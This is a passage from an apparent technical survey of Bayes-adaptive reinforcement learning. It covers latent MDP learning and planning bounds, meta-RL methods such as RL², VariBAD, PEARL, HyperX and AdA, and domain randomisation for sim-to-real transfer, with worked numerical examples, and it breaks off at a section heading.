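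An agent that uses posterior sampling can also explore when it is too late to use what it learns. With four pulls in the two-arm problem, the agent draws a new $p$ before each pull and chooses the unknown arm whenever the draw exceeds 0.6. It does so on the first pull with probability 0.4, and on the last pull it still sometimes chooses an arm it expects to be worse. Its expected total is about 2.325, less than the 2.4 it would get by ignoring the unknown arm. Over thousands of pulls this loss matters little, because the draws increasingly fall on the same side of 0.6.

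### Learning values without a model

The planners above need a belief about how the environment behaves, whereas model-free methods learn the values of actions directly. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2024) proves that model-free methods can in principle reach the Bayes-optimal policy, but argues that all earlier model-free methods aim at something else.

Some earlier methods are myopic because they calculate future values as if the agent's belief would never change. In the two-arm problem, a myopic agent values every future pull of the unknown arm at 0.5 and therefore never tries it. Other methods average each action's value over the possible environments as if the agent would know the true one after its next step, a shortcut that Cassandra and colleagues discuss. An agent that knew $p$ would earn 0.68 per pull on average, so with four pulls, the shortcut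 values the unknown arm at $0.5+3\times0.68=2.54$ and the safe arm at $0.6+3\times0.68=2.64$. It too would choose the safe arm, however many pulls remained. Over 1,000 pulls, either agent would earn 600, while an agent that knew $p$ would earn 680 on average.

Fellows and colleagues also state in Theorem 3.5 that the best policies under the averaging shortcut are mixtures of policies that are optimal for individual environments. This is true of posterior sampling but not of an agent that takes the action with the highest average value. In the two-door problem, for example, averaging makes the agent look first, although looking is optimal in neither environment. The theorem is therefore false for averaging as they define it. Their broader conclusion still holds, since averaging can fall far short of the Bayes-optimal policy, as in the two-arm problem.

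Their own method, the Bayesian Exploration Network (BEN), learns to predict the quantity

$$b=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(h',a')$$

the reward for an action plus the discounted value of the history $h'$ that follows. A network with a memory computes $Q$ from the whole history, so the values can take account of what the agent will learn. A second network represents how $b$ varies by chance, and a third represents the agent's uncertainty about the second.

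The advantage is that $b$ is a single number, whereas the next state may be a long list of numbers. Fellows and colleagues cite an estimate that, for the same accuracy, one standard way of learning a probability distribution needs 19 samples in two dimensions and 842,000 in ten. But BEN reaches the Bayes-optimal policy only if training runs to completion after every observation. This is infeasible, so in practice BEN takes only a few training steps, and the resulting policy is approximate. Its prior is also over the parameters of a network, and designers may find it hard to express what they know about friction or mazes in that form.

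One test of BEN used a seven-by-seven grid where an agent has to find four victims, avoid eight hazards and listen for clues about where they are. BEN learned to listen and solved the task. BootDQN+Prior, a leading earlier method, did better than PPO with a memory but did not learn to listen. In another test, BEN trained on related grids and then rescued all the victims in its one attempt at a new grid, while a variant meant to represent the averaging shortcut kept hitting hazards. However, that variant computed its values without the history, so it may have failed because it lacked memory, and the result is weak evidence about averaging.

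### How long the agent stays uncertain

Once an agent knows its environment, it can follow the optimal policy for that environment and stop planning over beliefs. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) uses this fact to measure how hard a Bayes-adaptive problem is. It assumes a finite list of candidate environments and defines the information horizon $I$ as the first step by which the agent is certain of its environment, whatever policy it follows and whatever happens.

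If the episode has $H$ steps, there are $S$ ordinary states and the planner distinguishes $X$ hyperstates, ordinary planning takes time proportional to $XH$. Planning over beliefs only up to the information horizon takes time proportional to

$$X I+S(H-I)$$

with the same factors in front. For a million hyperstates, 100 states, an episode of 1,000 steps and an information horizon of 10, this is about 1 per cent of the work.

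The definition is too strict for most of the problems discussed so far. In the two-arm problem, a policy that always pulls the safe arm learns nothing, so the information horizon is infinite. The robot on a possibly icy floor never becomes completely certain, because any number of slips could also happen on a dry floor. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that the measure can be infinite and suggest considering fewer policies. They also note that designers will rarely know the information horizon in advance.

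Their other proposal is to round beliefs to a finite set of nearby ones, so that a nearly certain agent counts as certain. If rounding moves a belief by at most $\delta$ and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the resulting policy loses at most

$$4\delta(H-1)H^2$$

from the first step onwards. For an episode of ten steps, limiting the loss to 0.1 would require $\delta$ to be about 0.000028. With two candidate environments, that means about 18,000 beliefs, which is manageable. But the number grows roughly as $(1/\delta)^{M-1}$ for $M$ candidates, so the guarantee soon becomes impractical.

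### When the environments are known

Planning is hard even when every possible environment is fully described. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton showed that finding the exact optimal policy for a latent MDP is PSPACE-hard, as Kwon and colleagues recount. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the solution takes. A fast algorithm for solving every latent MDP exactly would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

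Memoryless policies are easy to store, but finding the best one is still NP-hard. In a single MDP, the Bellman equation identifies the best action in each state from the values of the next states. A memoryless policy for a latent MDP must make the same choice in a given state in every environment, and whether that choice is a good compromise depends on the choices made in other states. With 20 states and four actions, there are about a trillion deterministic memoryless policies, and all known methods require a search that can grow exponentially in the worst case.

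These results concern the hardest problems of each kind, and approximate planning can be practical when there are few environments. Kwon and colleagues cite point-based value iteration, which calculates values only for a selection of beliefs. With $M$ environments and gaps of size $\epsilon$ between the selected beliefs, its running time grows as $\epsilon^{-O(M)}$, but only in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps. The planner has to cover a line of beliefs between 0 and 1 when there are two environments, and a nine-dimensional space when there are ten.

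### When the environments have to be learned

Learning raises a separate problem, because the agent may not know the list of environments at all and has to discover it over many episodes. Kwon and colleagues prove that in the worst case it needs on the order of

$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, where $S$, $A$ and $M$ are the numbers of states, actions and environments. Their abstract shortens this to $(SA)^M$.

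The proof uses a kind of combination lock. There are two equally likely environments, and the agent chooses two actions in a row. In the first environment, only the correct first action leads to the second step, and all others lead to a dead end. In the second environment, this is reversed. The agent therefore reaches the second step half the time whatever it does, and learns nothing about which first action was correct. The only reward is 1, for taking the correct second action in the first environment.

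The agent can find the combination only by trying pairs of actions until one gives a reward. With ten actions there are 100 pairs, and a lock with six environments and six steps has a million combinations. Larger state spaces allow locks with even more combinations. The difficulty comes from the number of environments, since longer episodes alone do not make the lock harder.

The lock becomes easy if someone tells the agent after each episode which environment it was in. The agent can then keep separate records for each environment and estimate its transitions in the usual way. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* proves that, if the total reward per episode is at most 1, the agent's cumulative shortfall over $K$ episodes is then at most about

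$$\sqrt{M\,\Gamma\,S\,A\,K}+M S^2 A$$

where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. The length of the episodes matters only logarithmically.

Consider mazes with 25 squares, four actions and at most four possible next squares. With five environments, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent needs about 400,000 labelled episodes to bring its average shortfall down to 0.1, or about 320 million unlabelled episodes in the worst case. With ten environments, these numbers rise to about 800,000 and a trillion. Designers who train in a simulator set the parameters themselves, so they have these labels and the worst case for learning does not apply to them, but they still have to solve the planning problem.

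### Environments that are easy to tell apart

Without labels, an agent may still be able to work out which environment an episode came from. Kwon and colleagues call environments strongly separated if, for every state and action, the probabilities of what happens next differ by at least a fixed amount between any two environments. Every step then gives some evidence about which environment the agent is in, so it can sort whole episodes by environment and learn each environment as an ordinary MDP. The combination lock is far from strongly separated, because many of its environments behave identically at most steps.

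Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, calculate how long the episodes have to be. If the transition probabilities of any two environments differ by at least $\delta$ in total variation distance, the chance of misidentifying the environment after $n$ steps is at most

$$M e^{-\delta^2 n/2}$$

For the robot on a possibly icy floor, $\delta$ is 0.6, the difference between slip probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The formula guarantees an error below 1 per cent after 30 steps, but 13 are enough if the robot checks whether it slipped on more than half of them.

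The 2021 algorithm of Kwon and colleagues needs a rough initial model of each environment to recognise which one the agent is in. In simulations with seven environments, a poor initial model led to a poor final policy. Kwon and colleagues could obtain a good initial model only under further assumptions, including an exploration policy that reaches every state in every environment. Earlier methods, including that of Hallak and colleagues, needed episodes long enough to try every action in every state several times.

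Chen and colleagues remove the need for a good initial model. Their algorithm learns from a polynomial number of episodes once the episode length exceeds roughly $\log(MS/\epsilon\delta)/\delta^2$. They also prove that no algorithm can do this for all separated problems if episodes are much shorter than $\log(M/\epsilon)/\delta^2$. These two bounds nearly match, so the required episode length is almost settled. Halving $\delta$, the difference between environments, makes the required episodes about four times as long.

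Separation helps much less with planning. Chen and colleagues prove that even approximating the best return in a known, separated latent MDP is NP-hard. Their planner considers every possible history for the first $2\log(M/\epsilon)/\delta^2$ steps, then plans for the most likely environment. For the icy-floor values with ten states and two actions, that is about 30 steps and up to $10^{39}$ histories. Under a standard assumption about how hard logic puzzles are to solve, no planner can do much better on every such problem.

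### Few environments, no separation

The 2021 lower bound left open whether an agent could learn efficiently without labels or separation when there are only a few environments. The obvious method, trying every sequence of actions, takes at least $A^H$ episodes of $H$ steps each. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) presents the first algorithm that avoids this exponential dependence on episode length without further assumptions about the environments.

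The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data and looks for a memoryless policy on which two of them make different predictions. It then gathers data by switching between such policies at up to $2M-1$ points in an episode, sometimes taking a random action at the switch. Several points are necessary because different models can have the same single-step averages, as in the earlier comparison between a fixed floor and one redrawn at every step. Once the remaining models make the same predictions for all memoryless policies, their predictions for policies with a memory are nearly the same too, so the agent can plan with any of them.

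The number of episodes is at most about

$$\bigl(M^4S^6A^4H^7\bigr)^{2M-1}\times\frac{M^4H^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithms and a factor for the number of candidate models. This matches the form of the 2021 lower bound, a polynomial raised to a power proportional to $M$, but the numbers are enormous. For two environments with ten states, two actions and ten steps, the first factor alone is about $10^{46}$, while there are only 1,024 sequences of actions to try. The guarantee improves on $2^H$ only when episodes last several hundred steps.

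## Can a policy learn to infer its environment through meta-learning?

Designers who can sample environments can train a network with memory in many of them, scoring it on its return over its whole time in each, instead of planning explicitly over beliefs. The best policy under that score is Bayes-optimal, even though the network is not programmed to keep a belief. Most of the meta-RL methods below use this idea.

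### Why the best policy is Bayes-optimal

At the start of each training run, chance draws an environment $\mathcal{M}$ from a distribution $p$. The network acts there for $H$ steps, a period that Beck and colleagues call a lifetime and that may include several episodes. Its memory starts empty and carries over from one episode to the next. After $N$ lifetimes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to raise

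$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|\,\pi_\theta,\mathcal{M}\Bigr]\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t^{(i)}$$

The middle expression is the policy's expected return in a latent MDP whose environments have the probabilities in $p$. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises this return by definition, so a network that reaches the maximum is Bayes-optimal.

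Suppose the robot with two steps left practises on 1,000 floors, half of them icy, and always chooses to walk for its first step. It slips on about 400 icy floors and 100 dry ones. Of the 500 floors where its first step was firm, 400 are dry. If it walks again on those 500 floors, it steps firmly about 340 times and slips 160 times, for an average reward of 0.36. After a first slip the numbers are reversed, and the average is −0.36. Training therefore makes the robot more likely to walk again after a firm step and less likely to after a slip. The belief calculation gave the same values, but here nobody told the network which floors were icy.

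*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that learning from the average outcome of lifetimes that share a history has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule, because each environment appears among those lifetimes in proportion to its posterior probability. BAMCP uses the same filtering but runs new simulations before every action, whereas a meta-trained network does this work once, during training.

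The argument holds only under three conditions. The network's memory must have room for everything in the history that affects later choices. With two levers of unknown payout and 20 pulls, for instance, the agent may have to act on any of 8,855 combinations of successes and failures. Training must also find the maximum, which the argument does not guarantee. The test environments must come from $p$, because training has made $p$ the network's prior. A later section covers test environments that do not come from $p$.

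### A policy that receives its belief

Methods differ in how much of the inference the network has to learn. In *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty*, Lee, Hou and colleagues (2019) do not require the network to learn any of it. They divide the range of each unknown parameter into bins and treat the centre of each bin as a candidate environment. After every step, a separate program updates the candidates' probabilities by Bayes' rule. The policy network receives the ordinary state and the list of probabilities, and learns how to act on them by trial and error in simulation.

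One test was a version of the tiger problem with rewards of 10 for the safe door, −100 for the tiger and −1 for listening. Their policy averaged 17.9, close to the 19.0 of a leading POMDP planner. A second policy, which received only the more likely position of the tiger, averaged −9.8. It could not tell whether that position was slightly more likely or almost certain, so it opened a door too early. If the agent hears correctly 85 per cent of the time, opening a door after listening once has an expected reward of $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$. They trained a third policy, which had no memory, for the worst case. It listened until time ran out and scored −19.9.

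The belief helped much less with simulated walking robots. When the experimenters varied the front leg lengths of a four-legged robot by up to 20 per cent, the policy with the full belief scored 117.0. The policy that received only the most likely leg lengths scored 111.7, and one trained only on legs of average length scored 116.5. Any movement reveals the leg lengths within a few steps, after which the most likely lengths contain nearly all the information in the belief. These scores come from the best of several training runs for each method, which may hide differences in reliability.

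This approach requires designers to list the candidates and calculate how probable each observation is under each one. With five bins per parameter, two parameters give 25 candidates and ten give nearly ten million.

### A policy that learns to form its belief

*VariBAD* (variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL; Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) represents each environment by a short vector $m$, whose meaning is learned rather than specified in advance. A recurrent network called the encoder takes the states, actions and rewards so far, $\tau_{:t}$, and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over $m$, written $q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})$. The policy receives the current state together with that mean and variance, so it can act differently when the estimate of $m$ is uncertain.

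A second network, the decoder, trains the encoder. It takes a value of $m$ and predicts the next state and reward at every step of the lifetime, including steps after time $t$. These later steps are known because training happens after the lifetime has ended. To help the decoder predict them, $m$ must carry information about parts of the environment that the agent has not yet visited.

The ideal would be to maximise the probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ that the decoder gives to the whole lifetime $\tau$, treating the actions as given. That requires an average over all possible $m$, which is too hard to compute. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives a lower bound that the designers can estimate by sampling:

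$$\log p_\theta(\tau)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\bigl[\log p_\theta(\tau\mid m)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,p(m)\bigr)=\mathrm{ELBO}_t$$

The first term is high when the encoder proposes values of $m$ that predict the lifetime well. The second penalises it for moving away from the prior $p(m)$ without good reason. VariBAD uses the encoder's output from the previous step as this prior, starting from a standard normal distribution. The full objective adds the policy's return:

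$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta,\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim p}\Bigl[J(\psi,\phi)+\lambda\sum_{t}\mathrm{ELBO}_t(\phi,\theta)\Bigr]$$

where $\psi$ are the policy's weights and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues train the policy separately and do not let its return influence the encoder, which makes training faster and more stable. The agent does not use the decoder after training.

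The encoder's output differs from the exact Bayesian belief because old evidence counts more than once. The previous output already reflects the earlier steps, and the decoder must then reconstruct those same steps again. This may do little harm, because the policy can learn to act well on a distorted belief as long as different true beliefs produce different outputs.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD in a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal that stays in place over several 15-step episodes. The agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, or 1 if it is on the goal. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD, averaged over 20 training runs, reached that level in the third episode. Its decoder's predicted chance of a reward fell to zero in each square the agent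 had searched, which indicates that VariBAD had inferred the goal was not there.

### A policy whose belief stays implicit

Without the decoder and its objective, VariBAD reduces to *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), an older and simpler method. *RL²* trains a single recurrent network to maximise its return. Besides the current state, the network receives its previous action, the resulting reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. Any belief about the environment exists only in the network's internal activity. The name refers to a slow reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the network to be a fast one.

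Duan and colleagues trained the network on randomly generated bandits and compared it with standard strategies, which they supplied with the true prior where the strategy could use one. These are average total rewards over 1,000 new problems:

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Posterior sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
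| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can score slightly higher than the Gittins index because the index is optimal for discounted rewards with no deadline, while these bandit problems end after a fixed number of pulls. The experimenters also had to approximate the index.

In the hardest setting, RL² performed much worse than an agent that used the Gittins index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate that agent, and it then performed equally well. The network therefore had enough memory to represent a better policy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

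The same pattern appeared in random MDPs with ten states and five actions. RL² earned 156.2 over ten episodes, compared with 150.2 for the best alternative, but over 100 episodes it earned 1,913.7, less than the 1,973.9 earned by an optimistic version of posterior sampling. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² does well over few episodes because it learns to stop exploring early when there is too little time to learn the whole environment.

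### A policy that acts on one guess

PEARL (Rakelly et al., 2019) also learns to infer a distribution over a vector that represents the environment. But its policy receives a single draw from that distribution and acts on it for a while before drawing again, much as in posterior sampling. In the grid with the hidden goal, an agent using posterior sampling repeatedly picks a square where the goal might be and walks straight there, often crossing squares it has already searched. This agent took six episodes to match one that knew the goal.

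PEARL infers the environment from a random selection of past steps and ignores their order. When the agent sees the full state, ignoring the order loses no information in principle, because the belief about the environment does not depend on it. PEARL loses information when it draws one sample from that belief and discards the rest of the distribution before choosing an action.

A network can also learn to act on guesses if its teacher already knows the environment. Ortega and colleagues describe a training scheme in which such an expert supplies the correct action at each step. The network learns to give each action the probability that the expert would take it, which is a form of posterior sampling. In the two-door problem, the network would never learn to look first, because the expert never needs to. The Gittins imitation worked because that teacher had no more information about the environment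 than the network did, so it demonstrated how to explore.

Zintgraf and colleagues also compared VariBAD, RL² and PEARL on four tasks with simulated robots, such as running in an unknown direction or at an unknown speed. Averaged over five training runs, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, with returns close to those of a policy that knew the task. PEARL began to perform well in the third episode. It was not designed to earn reward in the first, so this comparison provides little evidence about its usefulness where early mistakes are harmless. The running tasks also require little exploration, because the reward at each step shows whether the robot is moving correctly.

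### Do trained networks match Bayes-optimal agents?

Returns alone do not show whether a network computes anything like a belief. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, examined this on 14 small tasks whose exact solutions they could calculate. In ten of the tasks, a recurrent network predicted the next in a series of random observations, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits. The researchers trained ten networks on each task, with lifetimes of 20 steps.

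The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents, making nearly the same predictions and, in the bandits, earning nearly the same reward. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but later converged on the same behaviour.

The experimenters also tested whether the two kinds of agent store similar information. For a coin, the Bayes-optimal agent needs only the number of heads and the number of tails. They trained a small separate network to translate the recurrent network's internal state into these counts, and the Bayes-optimal agent gave the same output from the translated state as the recurrent network did from the original. The reverse translation worked less well, because putting a state derived from the counts into the recurrent network often changed its output.

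Mikulik and colleagues think the recurrent networks store more than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, but a network may represent them differently because nothing in training forces it to discard the order. This does not affect its return. The networks therefore contain the information in the belief, but not necessarily in the compact form a statistician would choose.

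The agreement in outputs is more convincing evidence than the similarity between internal states, because it appeared only after training. Untrained networks often showed the internal similarity too. A large recurrent network with random weights already retains most of its inputs, so a translator can recover the counts from it.

As expected, networks that saw only the last few steps did much worse than networks with memory, although on some tasks the difference almost disappeared when the window covered the whole lifetime. The experiments show that meta-training can find the Bayes-optimal policy when the task is simple and rewards are frequent. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that meta-training will converge to Bayes-optimal behaviour where possible. That conclusion is too strong, as the results on bandits with 50 arms had already suggested.

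### When training never discovers exploration

A network has to discover two things at once, how to gather information and how to use it, and neither pays without the other. In the two-door problem, an untrained network opens a door at random whether or not it has looked. Looking first therefore lowers its expected return from −4.5 to −4.6, and training at first discourages it. If the network follows what it saw with probability $q$, looking first is worth

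$$-0.1+q-10(1-q)=11q-10.1$$

which exceeds −4.5 once $q$ is above 0.51. A slight tendency to use the information is enough here, so training will probably get past the obstacle. Longer sequences of costly actions are much harder to find by chance.

*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a simulated robot that has to run either forwards or backwards. The robot receives no reward for its speed until it is more than five units from its starting point. The best strategy is to run far enough in one direction to find out whether it is correct, and to turn round if it is not. Six existing methods, including VariBAD, RL² and PEARL, earned average returns between −1.1 and −0.1, whereas the paper's method, HyperX, earned 819.6.

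A policy given the exact belief still had a return of only −3.0, so poor inference does not explain the failure. When the experimenters added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar combinations of position and belief, the return rose to 824. A bonus for unfamiliar positions alone gave a lower return, 639, because it offers no incentive to revisit familiar places after the belief has changed.

To measure unfamiliarity, HyperX uses a fixed network $g$ with random weights and trains a second network $f$ to copy its output on every hyperstate the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error,

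$$r^{\text{hyper}}(s,b)=\|f(s,b)-g(s,b)\|^2$$

which is large for hyperstates that $f$ has seldom seen. HyperX has to learn its belief with a VariBAD encoder, and early in training that belief is meaningless. A second bonus therefore rewards the agent for going where the decoder predicts badly, which supplies the data the encoder needs. With only the first bonus the return was 462, and with only the second it was −0.7. Both bonuses shrink during training, so the final policy maximises reward alone.

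In another experiment, a treasure was hidden somewhere on a circle around a mountain. The agent is penalised more for climbing the mountain than for walking in the grass, but it can see the treasure from the top. HyperX learned to climb first in all ten training runs. VariBAD, RL² and a third method always learned to walk round the circle, which is a competent way to search but not the best one.

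These agents do not disprove the Bayes-optimality claim, because it concerns the maximum of the objective, which they failed to reach. HyperX shows that better exploration during training can help. But designers usually cannot calculate the maximum for a realistic task, so they may not notice when an agent that explores sensibly and adapts quickly has missed a much better strategy, as the agents on the circle did.

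### Does the belief have to be explicit?

RL² has no separate belief, but it nearly matched VariBAD on the four running tasks. It did worse only on the task where the robot had to run forwards or backwards, although it also learned more slowly and less reliably. This fits the theory, because a general function of the history can represent any policy that depends on a belief. An explicit belief therefore does not raise the maximum return, though it may make the maximum easier to reach.

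Results on the sparse running task show when the extra components help. RL², which has no decoder and so cannot use the second bonus, scored 477 with an exploration bonus based on its internal state, compared with about 820 for HyperX. A method that learned its belief from the true task labels scored 840 with the first bonus alone. Designers who train in a simulator often have such labels and can use them in training even if the agent will not have them later.

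### Adaptation at a larger scale

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applies the RL² approach to a far larger set of tasks. Its agent, AdA, acts in simulated three-dimensional worlds, which it sees through a camera. Each task has a goal and a set of rules, some of which may be hidden. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touch. The agent has between 10 and 40 seconds per attempt and keeps its memory between attempts at the same task, so it can discover the rules in one attempt and use them in the next.

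AdA's memory is a transformer, a network that can access many earlier moments directly instead of compressing them into one running state. The agent improves by processing its recent experience while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. The largest version had 533 million parameters.

On 1,000 new tasks, AdA did as well on its first attempt as an agent trained only for single attempts, and it improved on over 80 per cent of the tasks when given more attempts. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose with practice about as quickly as that of human players. It failed some tasks that humans solved, including one where the player must use one object to move another, a situation rare in its training tasks. The scores count only the last attempt, so they show that AdA learns from experience but not that it balances exploration and reward optimally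 across all its attempts at a task.

A plain recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt in these worlds, but adding a mechanism for looking back at stored moments recovered most of the transformer's performance. RL²'s success with a plain recurrent network therefore does not extend to every task. Both results fit the memory condition, because AdA's tasks require an agent to remember details from hundreds of steps earlier.

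The choice of training tasks also mattered. Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from, so AdA's designers selected tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. This changes the distribution $p$, and therefore the policy that training favours. If the robot with two steps left were trained on floors that are icy 80 per cent of the time, it would learn to stand still from the start. Where floors are icy only half the time, it would then lose the 0.18 that walking first is worth. The designers accepted some distortion of this kind because selecting tasks worked much better than sampling them uniformly.

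### Transformers after AdA

In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) still treat AdA as the end point of the line of work that began with RL². They add that large general-purpose models increasingly show kinds of adaptation that once required special training. They argue that it is hard to tell whether such a model has learned how to learn without precise measures. The same question arises for language agents, which a later section discusses.

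Other researchers have used transformers in methods with an explicit belief. In *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Soufi Enayati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) replace VariBAD's recurrent encoder with a transformer that reads states and rewards but not actions, so that the belief does not depend on the policy that collected the data. They report that their method adapts faster and generalises better on ML-10, a set of robot-arm tasks, than earlier methods with an explicit task representation.

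Leaving out the actions is risky in general. In a bandit, for instance, the agent could not form the correct belief from a list of rewards without knowing which arm produced each one. The method is more plausible for a robot arm, because its actions can largely be inferred from its successive positions.

### How many training tasks are needed?

No general figure is known for how many training tasks a policy needs to generalise, but experiments give some idea of the range. Soufi Enayati and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which leading methods trained on 10 or even 45 robot-arm tasks usually struggled with new ones. In Zisselman and colleagues' hidden-maze experiment, 128 mazes were too few to prevent memorisation. AdA's designers compared pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. Agents of the same size did better on new tasks after training on the larger pool, and the difference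 was greater for the larger of two networks, which suggests that bigger networks overfit a small pool more easily.

These totals overstate the variety, because each task combines a world with a game. The smaller pool had 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and the larger had 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. The larger pool therefore had 125 times as many tasks, but only about ten times as many worlds and ten times as many games. AdA also cannot have practised on most of the larger pool. It trained for 100 billion steps, and each lifetime lasts at least 75 steps, so it had at most about 1.3 billion lifetimes, enough for roughly 5 per cent of the tasks.

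The number of training environments required depends on what the agent could gain by memorising them. If designers trained on only five goal positions in the grid with a hidden goal, the best policy for that training set would check those five squares and ignore the rest, however large its memory. Adding the remaining 16 or so positions would remove the problem. A maze with hidden walls has far too many layouts to include them all, so designers need enough mazes that learning to search earns more reward than learning to recognise each one.

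## When does training on randomised simulators carry over to a real system?

A simulator can generate as many training environments as designers want, but the policy has to work on a real machine whose parameters they know only roughly. In domain randomisation, designers sample new simulator parameters for every training episode, so the policy learns to cope with a range of values that should include the real ones.

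Researchers usually start by building a simulator that resembles the machine and calibrating it against measurements. They then choose a range for each parameter. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists common parameters, including mass, friction, motor strength, delays, sensor noise and outside disturbances. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's robotics team trained a robot hand entirely in simulation. By the end of training, the simulated cubes measured between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres and weighed between 36 and 158 grams. Even gravity varied, from 6 to 14 m/s², because the team expected very diverse training to teach the policy to adapt.

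The team also randomised the lighting, colours and camera positions for a network that located the cube in camera images. Without this randomisation, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With it, the errors were 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees on real images.

Drawing each parameter separately can produce odd combinations. The standard tool used in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) draws static and sliding friction independently, then lowers the sliding value to match the static one if it is higher. If both have the same range, half of the simulated surfaces end up with two identical coefficients. The experimenters avoided this by drawing the sliding value first and then a static value at least as high.

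### Why memory matters

Suppose a car drives round a series of bends. In each bend it earns its speed $v$ if $v$ is no higher than the grip of the road, and loses 1 if it skids. If designers draw the grip uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, a memoryless policy that drives at a speed in that range earns on average

$$v\,(1.5-v)-(v-0.5)$$

per bend. This is highest at $v=0.5$, so on a real road with a grip of 1.0 the car drives at half the possible speed. A range of 0.9 to 1.1 would produce a speed of 0.9. A range of 1.1 to 1.3 would produce a speed of 1.1, and the car would skid in every bend.

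If the car can sense the grip from how its tyres respond, a policy with memory can take the first bend at 0.5 and the rest at nearly 1.0, so the wide range reduces its performance only slightly. Engineers call this online system identification because the policy estimates the machine's parameters while operating it.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes the ideal result of training on randomised simulators as the optimal history-dependent policy of a latent MDP that draws each simulator with equal probability. This policy, written $\pi^*_{\mathrm{DR}}$, has the highest average return over the simulators, so it is Bayes-optimal for a uniform prior.

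### How large is the sim-to-real gap?

The sim-to-real gap is the return that a policy loses on the real system $\mathcal M^*$ compared with the best policy for that system:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^*_{\mathcal M^*}-V^{\pi}_{\mathcal M^*}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal M^*}$ is the policy's expected return on the real system, and $V^*_{\mathcal M^*}$ is the highest expected return that any policy can reach there. Chen and colleagues assume that the real system is one of the simulators, an assumption that a later section drops. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. For $M$ simulators, $S$ states and episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove these results, up to constant factors:

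| Situation | Gap |
|---|---|
| Any two simulators differ by at least $\delta$ for some state and action | at most $DM^3\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)/\delta^4$ |
| Simulators may be arbitrarily similar | at most $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ |
| Same, for any policy in the hardest cases | at least $\sqrt{DMH}$ |
| No limit on $D$, in the hardest cases | proportional to $H$ |

If episodes lengthen from 1,000 to 100,000 steps, the first bound grows less than fivefold. The second grows a little over tenfold, so the bound on loss per step falls to roughly a tenth of its earlier value. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) reports a tighter version of the first bound, with a single logarithm.

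A multi-armed bandit problem explains the square root. Suppose one of $M$ arms has an average reward $\epsilon$ higher than the others, so that finding it takes about $M/\epsilon^2$ pulls. If $\epsilon$ is about $\sqrt{M/H}$, the agent runs out of time before it can identify the arm, and losing $\epsilon$ on most pulls adds up to about $\sqrt{MH}$. This cannot happen when the simulators differ by a fixed $\delta$, because the time needed to tell them apart then hardly depends on $H$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper and lower bounds for similar simulators depend on $H$ in the same way but differ by a factor of $M\sqrt D$.

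### Why the trained policy cannot do much worse than a simple one

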